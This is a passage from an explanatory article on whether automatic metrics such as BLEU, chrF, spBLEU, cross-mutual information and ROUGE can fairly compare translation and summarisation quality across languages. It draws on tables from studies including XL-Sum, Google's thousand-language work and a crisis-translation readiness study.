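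Here H_LM(T) is the average number of bits per reference translation for a language model that sees only the target language. H_MT(T | S) is the average for the translation system, which also sees the source sentence. For the system translating English into Finnish, the figures are 158.6 and 60.6 bits, so seeing the English sentence lowers the average by 98.0 bits. The language models had the same design as the part of the translation system that generates text, and were trained on the same sentences.

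The bits are totals for whole sentences, so the number of words a language uses doesn't give it an advantage. If one Finnish word expresses the meaning of three English words, getting it right is worth about as many bits as getting all three right. The way a model splits words into pieces can still have a small effect, because a sentence can be split in several ways and the model usually scores only one of them.

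These are the results for seven of the languages and the average of all 20:

| | BLEU into English | BLEU out of English | XMI into English | XMI out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 50.6 | 50.2 | 103.8 | 108.1 |
| Greek | 50.0 | 45.5 | 105.3 | 111.0 |
| French | 44.9 | 45.7 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| German | 44.0 | 36.3 | 96.5 | 104.0 |
| Estonian | 39.3 | 27.7 | 92.8 | 100.2 |
| Dutch | 38.3 | 34.9 | 86.5 | 90.4 |
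| Finnish | 38.2 | 30.5 | 92.1 | 98.0 |
| Average of 20 | 43.5 | 38.7 | 96.9 | 102.1 |

Translating into English looks easier when measured by BLEU, but cross-mutual information makes translating out of English look easier for all 20 languages. Chance variation in training is unlikely to explain BLEU differences of this size. When Bugliarello and colleagues retrained four of the systems on resampled data, the scores varied with a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points.

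The word counts suggest that the metric could account for the whole 8-point BLEU gap, because Finnish words are longer. In the simple model above, a score of 38.2 in English corresponds to about 26 in Finnish if the system gets the same share of the content right and each Finnish word carries 1.4 times as much content as an English word. The actual Finnish score was 30.5, so the gap is smaller than this crude model predicts.

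The two measures also rank the target languages differently. French scores 18 BLEU points more than Estonian as a target, yet knowing the English sentence saves almost the same number of bits in predicting either translation. The measures largely agree on translation into English, where the target language is fixed. Their correlation across the 20 languages, calculated from the published scores, is 0.96 into English and 0.64 out of it.

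### Does this make translating out of English easier?

The paper's title overstates its results, because whether translating out of English is easier depends on whether difficulty is measured by the bits the source sentence saves or the bits still needed after reading it. With the source, the systems needed an average of 57.3 bits per sentence into English and 57.5 out of it, which is practically the same. The whole advantage of translating out of English comes from the bits needed without the source, which are 154.2 for English and an average of 159.6 for the other languages. There is therefore more uncertainty for the source to remove when the target is not English.

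French and Estonian differ in the same way. Estonian has slightly more bits saved but also more left over, 62.4 against 55.1. The bits left over may matter more to someone who wants to know how closely a system predicts the human translation, and French does better on that measure, as it does on BLEU.

For some pairs of languages, both figures give the opposite order from BLEU. Dutch scores 7 BLEU points more than Estonian as a target, but knowing the English sentence saves 10 fewer bits in predicting the Dutch translation and leaves 7 more. Dutch is last of the 20 target languages on both figures, yet it ranks above seven others by BLEU. These disagreements are stronger evidence against ranking target languages by BLEU than the reversal of the averages is.

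There is another reason to be careful with the averages. True mutual information, which a perfect model would measure, is symmetric: a Finnish sentence reveals exactly as much about its English translation as the reverse. Any difference between the two directions must therefore come from imperfections in the models. If "extra bits" means the bits a model needs beyond those of a perfect model, then

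XMI = mutual information + extra bits of the language model − extra bits of the translation system

A poor language model thus increases cross-mutual information. Languages with many word forms are harder to learn from 190,000 sentences, so their language models may have been further from perfect than the English one. That would make translation out of English look easier even if the translations were no better. The results are good evidence that the BLEU gap doesn't prove translation out of English is harder, but they don't establish that it is easier.

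Bugliarello and colleagues also found no significant evidence that translating into a morphologically rich language is harder. For systems translating out of English, cross-mutual information correlated at −0.13 with a standard measure of how many word forms the target language has. With 20 languages, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.33, so a moderate effect remains possible. Cross-mutual information is also designed to remove part of what people mean by difficulty. It factors out how hard the target language is to predict on its own, including many of its word endings, but someone reading a Finnish translation still needs those endings to be right.

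The only strong predictors found involved the variety of words in the text. Source texts with more distinct words relative to their length had lower cross-mutual information, with a correlation of −0.52 over all 40 systems. English has little such variety and was the source language for half of those systems, so this correlation partly reflects the difference between translating into and out of English. Among the 20 systems translating into English, the correlation was −0.47 and was no longer significant after correction for the number of features tested.

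### Comparisons within one target language

BLEU remains useful when the target language, references and tokenisation are fixed. It can compare two systems translating into Turkish, since neither gets credit for words that only partly match the references. It can also compare one system's translations into Turkish from several source languages, provided the source texts have the same content.

Lerner and Yvon apply this to current kinds of language model. They had five models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, translate 23,386 parliamentary sentences in all 420 directions between 21 languages. For each target language, they ranked the 20 source languages by BLEU, gave the lowest 0 points and the highest 19, and then averaged each source's points over the targets. This method, a Borda count, compares BLEU scores only within one target language, so differences in scale between target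 languages do not affect the ranking. English came first for every model, averaging 18.9 points. Lithuanian came last for four models, averaging 0.2 to 1.1 points, and second to last for the fifth, just ahead of Estonian.

The ranking does not show which languages are hardest to translate *into*. Estonian had the lowest BLEU scores as a target for Llama 3.1 70B, but those scores are not directly comparable with scores for other target languages. The ranking also counts a lead of 0.1 points as much as a lead of 10.

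Comparing scores for a single target language can also reveal specific faults. Llama 3.1 70B scored 8.2 from Czech into Slovenian, but between 19 and 32 from every other source language, including 24.9 from Slovak, a close relative of Czech. All these scores used the same Slovenian references, so neither the references nor the target language can explain the low score, and something must have gone wrong in translating from Czech into Slovenian.

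Comparisons between source languages can be unfair even when the target language is the same. The Parliament's translators sometimes worked through a third language, for instance from French into English and then into German. The German reference is then a translation of the English text, so a system that translates from English has an advantage over one that translates from French. Bugliarello and colleagues could not fully control for such effects.

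BLEU can also rank systems wrongly within one language. Kim and Kim had 25 professional translators rate the four English–Korean systems on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Human rating | BLEU on words |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 68.8 | 28.1 |
| System B | 67.2 | 28.9 |
| System P | 64.7 | 23.9 |
| System Q | 57.7 | 25.9 |

BLEU ranks B above A and, more seriously, Q above P. Four systems are too few to show how often this happens, but even a comparison unaffected by language differences depends on how well BLEU reflects quality.

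### Large language models and the target language

Bugliarello and colleagues trained their systems on equal amounts of every language, but large language models are trained on unequal amounts. According to Lerner and Yvon, 92 per cent of the text in Llama 3.1's initial training was English. The model may therefore actually be worse at writing Finnish than English, and low BLEU scores out of English may partly reflect this.

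*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the target language affects BLEU far more than the source does. For each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, the researchers averaged scores by source language and again by target language. The variance between targets was 9.3 times the variance between sources for Llama and 3.9 times for Aya. They suggest that the models may find it easier to understand a language than to write it fluently, or that the result may be an artefact of counting n-grams.

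*Omnilingual MT* (2026) gives some support to the first explanation. It reports that translating into English is often easier than translating into other languages, as measured by xCOMET, a metric trained to predict human judgements instead of counting shared words. This makes n-gram matching less likely to be the whole cause. But xCOMET's scale also differs between languages, so comparing scores across target languages remains uncertain.

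Cross-mutual information could help to separate the two explanations, but it is hard to apply to the leading models. It requires the probability that the model assigns to a given reference translation, and many commercial services return only the generated text. It also requires a language model for the target language. With a general-purpose model, researchers could use the same model without the source sentence, as *Apples to Apples?* does when it compares language models by the likelihood of whole sentences. The number of bits saved would then depend partly on the prompt. For example, if the prompt specifies a parliamentary speech in Finnish, the source sentence adds less information. Cross-mutual information also scores the human reference rather than the model's own output, so it would not measure the quality of the translation a user receives.

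## Translation scored by shared characters: chrF over hundreds of languages

BLEU gives no credit for a Turkish word that is right except for one letter. In 2015, Popović introduced chrF, a metric that compares runs of characters instead of runs of words, so a nearly correct word gets most of the credit. Researchers who work with many languages often prefer it to BLEU. Its scores depend less on word length, but spelling and script still affect them.

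### How chrF works

For each length n from 1 to 6, chrF counts the character n-grams that the output and the reference share, normally after removing the spaces. Precision is the share of the output's n-grams that match, as in BLEU, and recall is the share of the reference's. If P is the average of the six precisions and R the average of the six recalls, then

chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

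The usual value of β is 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. A precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6 give a score of 63, while swapping the two values gives 75. Leaving something out therefore lowers the score more than adding something unnecessary.

A variant called chrF++ adds single words and pairs of words, then averages over all eight kinds of n-gram. Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a help page from a translation software company, lists these settings as the de facto standard.

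In the earlier example, a system wrote "in your houses" instead of "in our houses", or *evlerinizde* instead of *evlerimizde* in Turkish. Without spaces, the matches are:

| Length of run | English, share of output | English, share of reference | Turkish, both shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11/12 | 11/11 | 10/11 |
| 2 | 9/11 | 9/10 | 8/10 |
| 3 | 7/10 | 7/9 | 6/9 |
| 4 | 6/9 | 6/8 | 4/8 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 5/7 | 2/7 |
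| 6 | 4/7 | 4/6 | 1/6 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The English phrase scores 78 and the Turkish one 55. The Turkish phrase now gets some credit, but the same mistake still lowers its score more. The wrong letter is in the middle of the Turkish word, where it breaks up to five of the reference's runs of any given length. In English, the extra "y" comes near the start of the phrase and breaks at most two.

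The English score is also higher because "your" contains "our". If the system instead writes "in their houses" in English or *evlerinde* in Turkish, the scores are 53 for English and 45 for Turkish. Although chrF doesn't depend on where a language puts its spaces, it does depend on how similarly the right and wrong words are spelled.

Over the whole sentence about the waiting children, with "your" for "our", the metrics compare as follows:

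| | English | Turkish | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 59.5 | 0 | 59.5 |
| chrF++ | 88.0 | 77.9 | 10.1 |
| chrF | 90.9 | 85.8 | 5.1 |

The difference is about twice as large with chrF++ as with chrF, because chrF++ also counts matching words and word pairs, which brings back some of BLEU's dependence on word length.

Researchers can score a whole test set by pooling the matches from all its sentences, as they normally do for BLEU, or by scoring each sentence separately and taking the average. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, point out that the two methods weight sentences differently. Suppose 9 of 10 n-grams match in a short sentence and 45 of 90 in a long one. Pooling gives 54 per cent, while averaging the two sentence scores gives 70 per cent. Only 10 of the 345 translation papers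 they examined specified the method used for BLEU, so published scores may differ solely because researchers used different methods.

Cavalin and colleagues also conclude that averaging agrees better with human judgements, but this result is doubtful. They compared the pooled scores with averages of pooled scores from 1,000 random resamples of the same sentences, which should be almost identical. The agreement was hardly better than for a score based on a single sentence, so the calculation may contain an error.

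### Points for unrelated text

Two sentences in the same alphabet nearly always share some letters, so even a useless translation usually gets a chrF score above zero. For example, when GPT-4o was translating from Nigerian Fulfulde, a West African language, into English, it wrote "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." The reference was "since you have a fever". The two have no words in common, so BLEU finds no matches. But they share ten single characters, four pairs (such as "ou"), two runs of three and one run of four, which gives a chrF of 14.

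Longer texts share even more. If the output has the same letters as the reference, in the same numbers, but no run of two or more characters matches, precision and recall are both 1/6 and chrF is about 17. Longer runs that are common in the language, such as "the" or "ing" in English, raise the score further. The score is zero only when the texts have no character in common. This can happen when a system writes in the wrong script, but even then a shared digit or comma raises the score above zero.

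This is an offset, as in the straight-line formula, and its size depends on the writing system. English has 26 letters, so chance matches are frequent. The Ethiopic script, used for Amharic and Tigrinya, has more than two hundred characters, most of which stand for a consonant together with a vowel. The greeting *selam* has five letters in the Latin alphabet but only three characters in Ethiopic. Two unrelated Amharic sentences therefore share fewer characters than two unrelated English ones, and one wrong vowel makes a larger part of a word wrong.

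### BLEU and chrF in Google's thousand-language system

The two metrics can give very different impressions of the same translations. In *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages*, Bapna, Caswell and colleagues (2022) describe how Google added 24 languages to Google Translate. To test the system, they had people translate 1,200 English sentences into 38 languages, and they relied almost entirely on chrF.

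They considered BLEU unsuitable because many of these languages build very long words. In Kalaallisut, the main language of Greenland, "I have a cat who is lazy" is *Qitsuuteqarpunga eqiasuttuuvoq*. A two-word sentence gives BLEU very little to match. They also could not use metrics trained on human ratings, because neither the ratings nor the language models those metrics require existed for these languages.

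Bapna and colleagues also asked people to rate translations from 0 (nonsense or the wrong language) to 6 (perfect). These are some of the results for translation from English:

| | BLEU | chrF | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | about 35 | 57.5 | 2.7 |
| Ilocano | 24.2 | 54.9 | 4.7 |
| Sepedi | 20.3 | 47.6 | 3.4 |
| Dogri | 15.3 | 40.7 | 4.5 |
| Kalaallisut | 5.3 | 40.6 | 3.2 |
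| Oromo | 3.8 | 40.1 | 4.4 |
| Luganda | 3.7 | 39.8 | 3.9 |
| Tigrinya | 3.7 | 22.1 | 5.4 |

Dogri, a language of northern India, has four times the BLEU score of Oromo, which is spoken in Ethiopia and Kenya, but almost the same chrF. To find the languages where the metrics disagreed most, the researchers used a rough conversion based on languages with fewer word endings:

expected BLEU = 0.75 × chrF − 15

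For Dogri, the formula gives a BLEU of 15.5, close to the actual 15.3. For Oromo, it gives 15.1, four times the actual score. The languages where BLEU fell furthest below the formula's result, such as Luganda, Lingala, Quechua and Sanskrit, mostly have long or heavily inflected words. The formula also shows the effect of chance overlap, since a chrF of 20 corresponds to a BLEU of zero.

This pattern is good evidence that BLEU is too low for those languages relative to the others, but it doesn't show that chrF puts them on a common scale. Oromo spelling has many doubled letters, as in the language's own name, *Afaan Oromoo*, and Bapna and colleagues suspect that these inflate its chrF. A correct long vowel gives two matching characters where another language would give one.

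The human ratings don't support a common scale either. Tigrinya has the lowest chrF in the table but the highest human rating. Native speakers confirmed that the Tigrinya references were good, and the researchers call the low scores "something of a mystery". The script may explain part of the low chrF, but it can't easily explain the low BLEU, which counts whole words.

Nigerian Pidgin has the opposite problem. It is closely related to English, and the system often wrote another variety of English instead, including American slang. The output shared many characters with the reference, but raters judged a fifth of the translations to be nonsense or in the wrong language, and native speakers confirmed they were unusable. The researchers saw a milder form of this in Maithili and Bhojpuri, which are so close to Hindi that a system can also earn a high score by writing poor Hindi.

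Across 27 of the languages, the correlation between chrF and the human ratings, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.35. Without Tigrinya and Nigerian Pidgin, it is close to zero. These results give no sign that a higher chrF in one language than in another means a better translation. They don't prove that chrF failed, however, because each language had its own raters, whose standards may have differed, and Bapna and colleagues warn that the ratings are hard to compare across languages.

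Faulty reference translations can also lower scores in languages with few professional translators. Bapna and colleagues found that several languages scored extremely low, some below 1 BLEU, despite plenty of clean training text. In two of these languages, native speakers found faults in the references and often preferred the system's translations.

Even text that looks identical can fail to match, because a computer can store the same visible letter under different codes. Chechen has a letter that looks like a capital I. In Chechen text from the web, writers used its official code only 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with 33.6 per cent for the Latin letter I and 30.4 per cent for the digit 1. If the output uses one code and the reference another, chrF counts every such letter as an error.

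### Chinese and Japanese

In Chinese and Japanese, a single character often carries as much meaning as an English word or word part, so chrF behaves much like BLEU. "In our houses" is 在我们的房子里 and "in your houses" is 在你们的房子里. These differ in one of seven characters and get a chrF of 49, compared with 78 for the English pair and 55 for the Turkish. SacreBLEU also splits Chinese into characters, so both metrics count runs of characters, up to four for BLEU and six for chrF.

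chrF++ also compares words, which causes another problem for languages written without spaces. The software may treat a whole clause or sentence as one word, which will almost never match. Two of the eight parts of the score are then close to zero, which can lower the total by up to a quarter.

### One learned tokeniser for every language

Another approach keeps BLEU but changes what counts as a word. Goyal and colleagues introduced spBLEU, which does this, in 2021 along with Flores-101, a set of sentences translated into 101 languages. A program learns a vocabulary of common character sequences from text in all the languages, then splits every output and reference into pieces from that vocabulary before the ordinary BLEU formula is applied. A common word stays whole, while a longer or rarer one becomes several pieces. For instance, *evlerimizde* might become *evler*, *imiz* and *de*, so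 a translation that got only the middle piece wrong would still match the other two.

This applies the same procedure to every language. Researchers no longer need a special tokeniser for Chinese or Japanese, and partly matching words receive some credit in languages with long words. But the pieces aren't necessarily equal in meaning or difficulty. The program learns its vocabulary from sample text, so it may split a language with little text into very short pieces, which match more easily by chance. Scores also depend as much as before on the translator's choice of words. As noted earlier, spBLEU scores still differed between languages when researchers had inserted the same number of errors.

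Bapna and colleagues reported spBLEU for some of their languages on Flores-101:

| From English into | BLEU, Google's test | chrF, Google's test | spBLEU, Flores-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 3.5 | 34.9 | 24.7 |
| Luganda | 3.7 | 39.8 | 17.3 |
| Sorani Kurdish | 9.4 | 44.2 | 28.5 |
| Assamese | 9.6 | 40.6 | 29.1 |
| Fulfulde | 9.9 | 37.2 | 2.5 |
| Sepedi | 20.3 | 47.6 | 32.5 |

Lingala moves from last place on BLEU to the middle on spBLEU, as one would expect if its long words had held it back. But Fulfulde, which scored nearly three times as high as Lingala on BLEU, scores only a tenth as high on spBLEU. The tokeniser probably didn't cause so large a fall, because chrF also gives partial credit for parts of words, and Fulfulde scores slightly higher than Lingala on it. The two tests use different sentences and reference translations. Fulfulde has many regional varieties, so the Flores-101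 translators may have used a different variety from the one the system produces.

### One system in nearly two hundred languages

A larger set of scores comes from NLLB-3.3B, a translation model that Meta built for about 200 languages. Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, used it to translate English tests for language models. To check its quality, they calculated chrF++ on 100 sentences per language from Flores-200, the successor to Flores-101. The scores run from 11 for Kanuri in Arabic script to 68 for Portuguese:

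| | chrF++ |
|---|---|
| French | 67.2 |
| Finnish | 51.3 |
| Acehnese, Latin script | 42.4 |
| Amharic | 30.2 |
| Japanese | 24.8 |
| Acehnese, Arabic script | 18.4 |
| Chinese, simplified characters | 17.0 |

Chance can't explain differences this large. When Bapna and colleagues split their 1,200 sentences in half, the scores for the two halves differed by only about 0.5 chrF points on average. If the Flores sentences vary to a similar degree, a score based on 100 of them has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 2 points.

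Meta's model probably translates better into French than into Amharic, since far more French text is available for training, but the scores don't show that it is more than twice as good. Each Amharic character carries more information, Amharic words are longer, and there may be more correct ways to word a translation. All of these would lower the Amharic score even if the translations were equally good. The table has only one number per language, which is not enough to estimate quality, offset and slope separately.

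The problem is especially clear in Acehnese, a language of Sumatra, whose two versions differ only in script. The score is 24 points lower in Arabic script than in Latin script. The model may have been trained on little Acehnese in Arabic script and so write it badly. Arabic script also tends to leave out some vowels, so there may be fewer easy matches, and spelling may be less settled. To separate these causes, researchers could convert the model's Latin-script output into Arabic script and score it against the Arabic-script references. If it still scored about 42, most of the drop would come from the model's poor command of the script. If it scored close to 18, the metric would be the more likely cause. The conversion would have to be reliable, which is difficult where several spellings are possible.

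For Chinese, there is separate evidence that a score of 17 doesn't mean useless output. Choenni and colleagues ran a language model, XLM-R Large, on human translations of four tests and on the NLLB translations. These were its accuracies in Chinese:

| | Human translation | NLLB translation |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (recognising paraphrases) | 83 | 82 |
| XStoryCloze (choosing the ending of a story) | 87 | 86 |
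| XCOPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 72 | 73 |
| XNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) | 79 | 74 |

Only XNLI shows a clear loss in accuracy. A model can answer such questions from an awkward translation, so the results don't show that the Chinese translations were as good as the French. But if the Chinese had been as much worse as the chrF++ scores of 17 and 67 imply, accuracy should have fallen much further. The researchers found no meaningful correlation across languages between chrF++ and accuracy on the human translations.

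They used chrF++ more safely when choosing between two versions of NLLB, because they compared the versions within the same languages. The larger version did substantially better in languages with little training data.

### One threshold for every language

People who need translations in an emergency want to know whether a system is good enough, and a comparison within one language doesn't tell them that. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tried to answer this question in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* for Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. They scored translations of 2,100 pandemic-related sentences between English and 36 languages. They called a system's translations usable if it scored above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++, "borderline" if it passed only one threshold, and unusable if it passed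 neither.

The threshold of 30 comes from a table in Google's documentation, which describes BLEU scores of 30 to 40 as "understandable to good translations". The threshold of 45 comes from the developers of NLLB, who had used it as a minimum in work on detecting toxic language. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that BLEU isn't fully comparable between languages. They argue that the scores are still useful, that other automatic metrics don't cover many of the languages, and that they couldn't afford human evaluation. Aid workers already use these tools with little guidance. Some emergency managers have judged a tool's quality in every language by its output in the one language a colleague spoke.

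That is a good reason to publish the scores, but a single threshold makes a strong assumption. In terms of offset and slope, a threshold T corresponds to

quality = (T − offset) / slope

A uniform chrF++ threshold assumes that a given score reflects the same translation quality in every language. Suppose the score equals 20 + 0.5 × quality in one language and 15 + 0.4 × quality in another. A score of 45 then requires a quality of 50 in the first language and 75 in the second. If a quality of 50 is enough for users, translations of quality 60 are usable in both languages, but a threshold of 45 would reject them in the second.

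Bansal and colleagues checked their thresholds with a small human evaluation. Four people rated translations from Hindi, Lingala, Eritrean Tigrinya and Dinka into English, on a scale where 3 out of 5 meant barely usable. The translations came from two systems, one of which did not support Dinka, so there were seven average ratings. These averages correlated at 0.94 with BLEU and 0.97 with chrF++, and linear fits put a rating of 3 at a BLEU of 23.5 and a chrF++ of 45.1.

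These results support a chrF++ threshold of about 45 for translation into English. They don't show whether 45 is right for translation into Amharic or Turkish, because all seven sets of translations were into English. Google's earlier ratings give little reason to expect that it is. Of the 27 languages examined above, the six with a chrF above 45 had an average human rating of 3.8, and the other 21 averaged 4.0. A cut-off at 45 would have accepted Nigerian Pidgin and rejected Tigrinya. That comparison uses chrF rather than chrF++ and raters with different standards, but a threshold that worked in every language should have separated the groups better.

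Requiring a BLEU score of 30 as well brings back the problem that chrF++ was supposed to reduce. Several languages passed the character-based threshold and failed the word-based one:

| Best system from English | BLEU | chrF++ | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farsi (Google) | 29.9 | 56.4 | Borderline |
| Hausa (Microsoft) | 28.8 | 53.4 | Borderline |
| Bengali (Microsoft) | 21.5 | 51.4 | Borderline |

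Farsi missed the BLEU threshold by 0.15 points. If the threshold were 23.5, the value from the human evaluation, Farsi and Hausa would both count as usable, although that value too comes only from translations into English.

Chinese, Khmer and Burmese are written without spaces between words, so the researchers computed BLEU on characters and replaced chrF++ with chrF, but kept the thresholds of 30 for BLEU and 45 for chrF. They note that BLEU scores on characters tend to be inflated. In Khmer, every system scored above 50 on BLEU, so that threshold excluded none of them. In Chinese, the chrF threshold was harder to pass. GPT-5.4 scored 47.9 on BLEU but 43.7 on chrF, so the rule classifies its Chinese as borderline, the same as Microsoft's Bengali. Chinese has far more training text than Bengali, and the low chrF scores that are normal for Chinese seem a likelier explanation than poor translation.

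Among the 20 languages that aid organisations had given priority, the study finds usable translation from English only into Khmer and Lingala. Khmer qualifies partly because of the more generous BLEU setting, and Lingala only because of Microsoft's system, whose chrF++ of 65.6 was 19 points ahead of the next system's. All the systems translated the same sentences, so a difference in scale can't explain that lead. Microsoft's system may be much better, or its training data may have included the test translations, a problem the researchers suspect in some of the highest scores for other languages.

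For many of the remaining languages, a low score isn't enough to conclude that the translations would fail in use. Very low scores are more informative. Systems translating from Dinka and Kanuri into English, a target language for which the researchers had human ratings, often produced sentences unrelated to the original.

Thresholds could still work if researchers set them separately for each target language. For Amharic, for example, people would rate translations of varying quality, and researchers would find the score at which the average rating reaches the minimum for use. Bansal and colleagues did this for English with 294 rated pairs per person. Repeating it in 36 languages would take many more raters, who would also have to agree on what "usable" means. Until then, the scores are more reliable for tracking one system over time in one translation direction. Google's chrF++ from Somali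 into English fell from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025 and recovered to 59.4 in 2026. Because the test was the same each time, the drop gave anyone who relied on the system in 2025 reason to worry, whatever a score of 37 would mean in another language.

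## News summaries scored by ROUGE in many languages

A summary, unlike a translation, leaves out most of its source, so two good summaries of one article can differ in content as well as wording. This makes summaries harder to judge than translations by the words they share with a reference. ROUGE (Lin, 2004), the usual metric for summaries, measures this overlap.

### How ROUGE counts

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the output and the reference share, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of consecutive words. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Researchers usually report a balance of precision and recall, which works out as

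score = 100 × 2 × matches / (length of output + length of reference)

with both lengths in words, or in word pairs for ROUGE-2.

Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned after protests in the capital" and the output is "After a protest in the capital the minister resigns". Six words match, counting "the" twice, so ROUGE-1 is 100 × 12/17, or 71. Three pairs of adjacent words match ("in the", "the capital" and "the minister"), so ROUGE-2 is 40. The longest sequence of words that both sentences share in the same order is "after in the capital", so ROUGE-L is 47.

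"Resigned" and "resigns" do not match, and nor do "protests" and "protest". Researchers often deal with this by first running a *stemmer*, a program that cuts off word endings, on both texts. The same summary then scores much higher:

| | Without stemming | With stemming |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 71 | 94 |
| ROUGE-2 | 40 | 67 |
| ROUGE-L | 47 | 59 |

### BBC summaries in 45 languages

Many BBC articles open with a bold paragraph that sums up the story. Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021), in *XL-Sum*, used these paragraphs as references and collected about a million articles in 44 languages, counting Serbian twice because the BBC publishes it in two scripts. They then trained mT5, a multilingual language model, to write the summaries. A newer version of the dataset adds Traditional Chinese, and Hugging Face's *mT5_multilingual_XLSum_rust*, a page for the trained model, lists its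 scores in all 45:

| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 48.2 | 23.8 | 37.4 |
| Urdu | 39.6 | 18.4 | 32.8 |
| English | 37.6 | 15.2 | 29.9 |
| Turkish | 32.9 | 15.6 | 29.3 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 29.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
| Azerbaijani | 21.4 | 9.5 | 19.3 |
| Burmese | 16.0 | 5.1 | 14.2 |

A shortage of training articles is probably not the main reason for the low scores in Azerbaijani and Amharic, although Hasan and colleagues suggest it is. In the original dataset, Azerbaijani had 7,332 articles and Japanese had 7,585, yet Japanese scores more than twice as high. Scottish Gaelic had the fewest articles, 1,101, and still scores 8 points more than Azerbaijani. The model's earlier, general training may have included more text in some languages than in others, but the articles and the scoring software also differ between languages.

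### Different articles in each language

XL-Sum is a localised test set, so some languages may have harder articles or less suitable references. Hasan and colleagues had people check about 250 article-reference pairs in each of ten languages. The reference, a bold paragraph from the article, conveyed what the article was about in 99.7 per cent of the English pairs but only 84.7 per cent of the Spanish ones. Most of the failures came from opinion pieces and blog posts, where a good summary would score badly because the reference is not really a summary.

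References also contain details that the article does not, such as a person's first name. This was true of 43 per cent of the Spanish references and 25 per cent of the Arabic ones. A French reference is about 12 per cent as long as its article, while a Portuguese one is less than 6 per cent as long, so a Portuguese summariser has more chances to choose facts that the BBC's writer left out.

A reference that reuses the article's wording is easier to match, because a model can copy the same words. Hasan and colleagues measured how much of each reference is new:

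| | Words not in the article | Four-word runs not in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 30% | 96% |
| English | 32% | 98% |
| French | 35% | 93% |
| Russian | 49% | 98% |
| Arabic | 50% | 98% |

Russian references seem to copy far less than English ones, but the measure of copying, like ROUGE, treats a Russian noun with two different endings as two different words. About 7 per cent of the four-word runs in French references appear in the article, compared with 2 per cent in English. This may help explain why French scored slightly higher than English on ROUGE-2 in the original experiment, although it scored lower on ROUGE-1.

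Revising the dataset can change how languages rank. In the original experiment, Portuguese and Spanish had nearly equal ROUGE-1 scores, at 31.1 and 30.9. With the newer version of the dataset, Portuguese scores 37.2 and Spanish 31.5. According to *Optimizing Abstractive Summarization With Fine-Tuned PEGASUS* (2026), that version has better text extraction, more data and larger test sets. The extra training data may account for some of the rise in Portuguese, so it isn't clear how much is due to the test articles.

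### Stemmers for some languages only

*Multilingual ROUGE Scoring*, the PyPI documentation for a port of the XL-Sum scoring software, lists stemmers for 18 languages and word splitters for Chinese, Thai, Japanese and Burmese. Of the 45 sets in XL-Sum, nine have a stemmer, five have a word splitter (counting both kinds of Chinese) and 31 have neither. For those 31, the software only removes punctuation, so words with different endings don't match.

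Turkish has a stemmer, but its close relative Azerbaijani does not. Suppose a summary mistakenly says "in your houses" where the reference says "in our houses" (*evlerimizde* in Turkish, *evlərimizdə* in Azerbaijani). A stemmer that removes all the endings would reduce both Turkish words to *ev* and count a match, giving full credit for the mistake. The Azerbaijani words would not match.

Related languages with and without a stemmer give a rough idea of the effect on ROUGE-1:

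| With a stemmer | Score | Without a stemmer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 32.9 | Azerbaijani | 21.4 |
| Russian | 32.2 | Ukrainian | 24.0 |
| Bengali | 29.6 | Gujarati | 22.0 |
| Hindi | 38.6 | Urdu | 39.6 |

Turkish had four times as many articles as Azerbaijani in the original dataset, but Ukrainian had more than Russian, and Gujarati had more than Bengali. Serbian is a useful comparison because its Cyrillic and Latin sets are almost the same size and neither script has a stemmer. It scores 23.8 in Cyrillic and 21.6 in Latin script, a much smaller gap than those in the first three rows. Urdu is the exception, since it scores well without a stemmer. Researchers could measure the effect of stemming directly by rescoring the existing Turkish and Russian summaries without it.

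Word splitting can raise scores as well. Hasan and colleagues think the high Japanese scores may come from a program that cuts the text into very small pieces, an effect also seen with BLEU. Another tool, on GitHub, splits Chinese and Japanese into single characters, so its scores are not comparable with those from a tool that keeps words whole.

### Scripts that the English software deletes

Many researchers calculate ROUGE with a Hugging Face program that relies on Google's version of the metric, whose default rules suit only English. A developer's notes, *rouge score*, explain that Google's code replaces every character it does not count as alphanumeric with a space, which removes Japanese text. In the forum thread *ROUGE score problem*, a user reported scores of zero on every measure. A reply explains that the program drops all non-English characters and suggests adding the codes for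 Arabic, Kurdish and Farsi letters to the permitted range of a to z and 0 to 9. Under the default rules, even a word-for-word copy of an Arabic reference would score zero.

A row of zeros is easy to notice. A greater danger is a misleadingly high score, which can occur because the tokenizer keeps digits and unaccented Latin letters. If two Chinese summaries both mention "Windows 10" and contain no other Latin letters or digits, they will get a perfect score even if the rest of their text is completely different. The tokenizer also removes accented letters, so the French word *élève* (pupil) becomes the fragments "l" and "ve". Another thread, *Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?*, confirms that Hugging Face uses Google's rules by default. Researchers can now supply their own, so a published ROUGE score outside English means little unless the paper names the software and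 settings.

### The same articles in 24 languages

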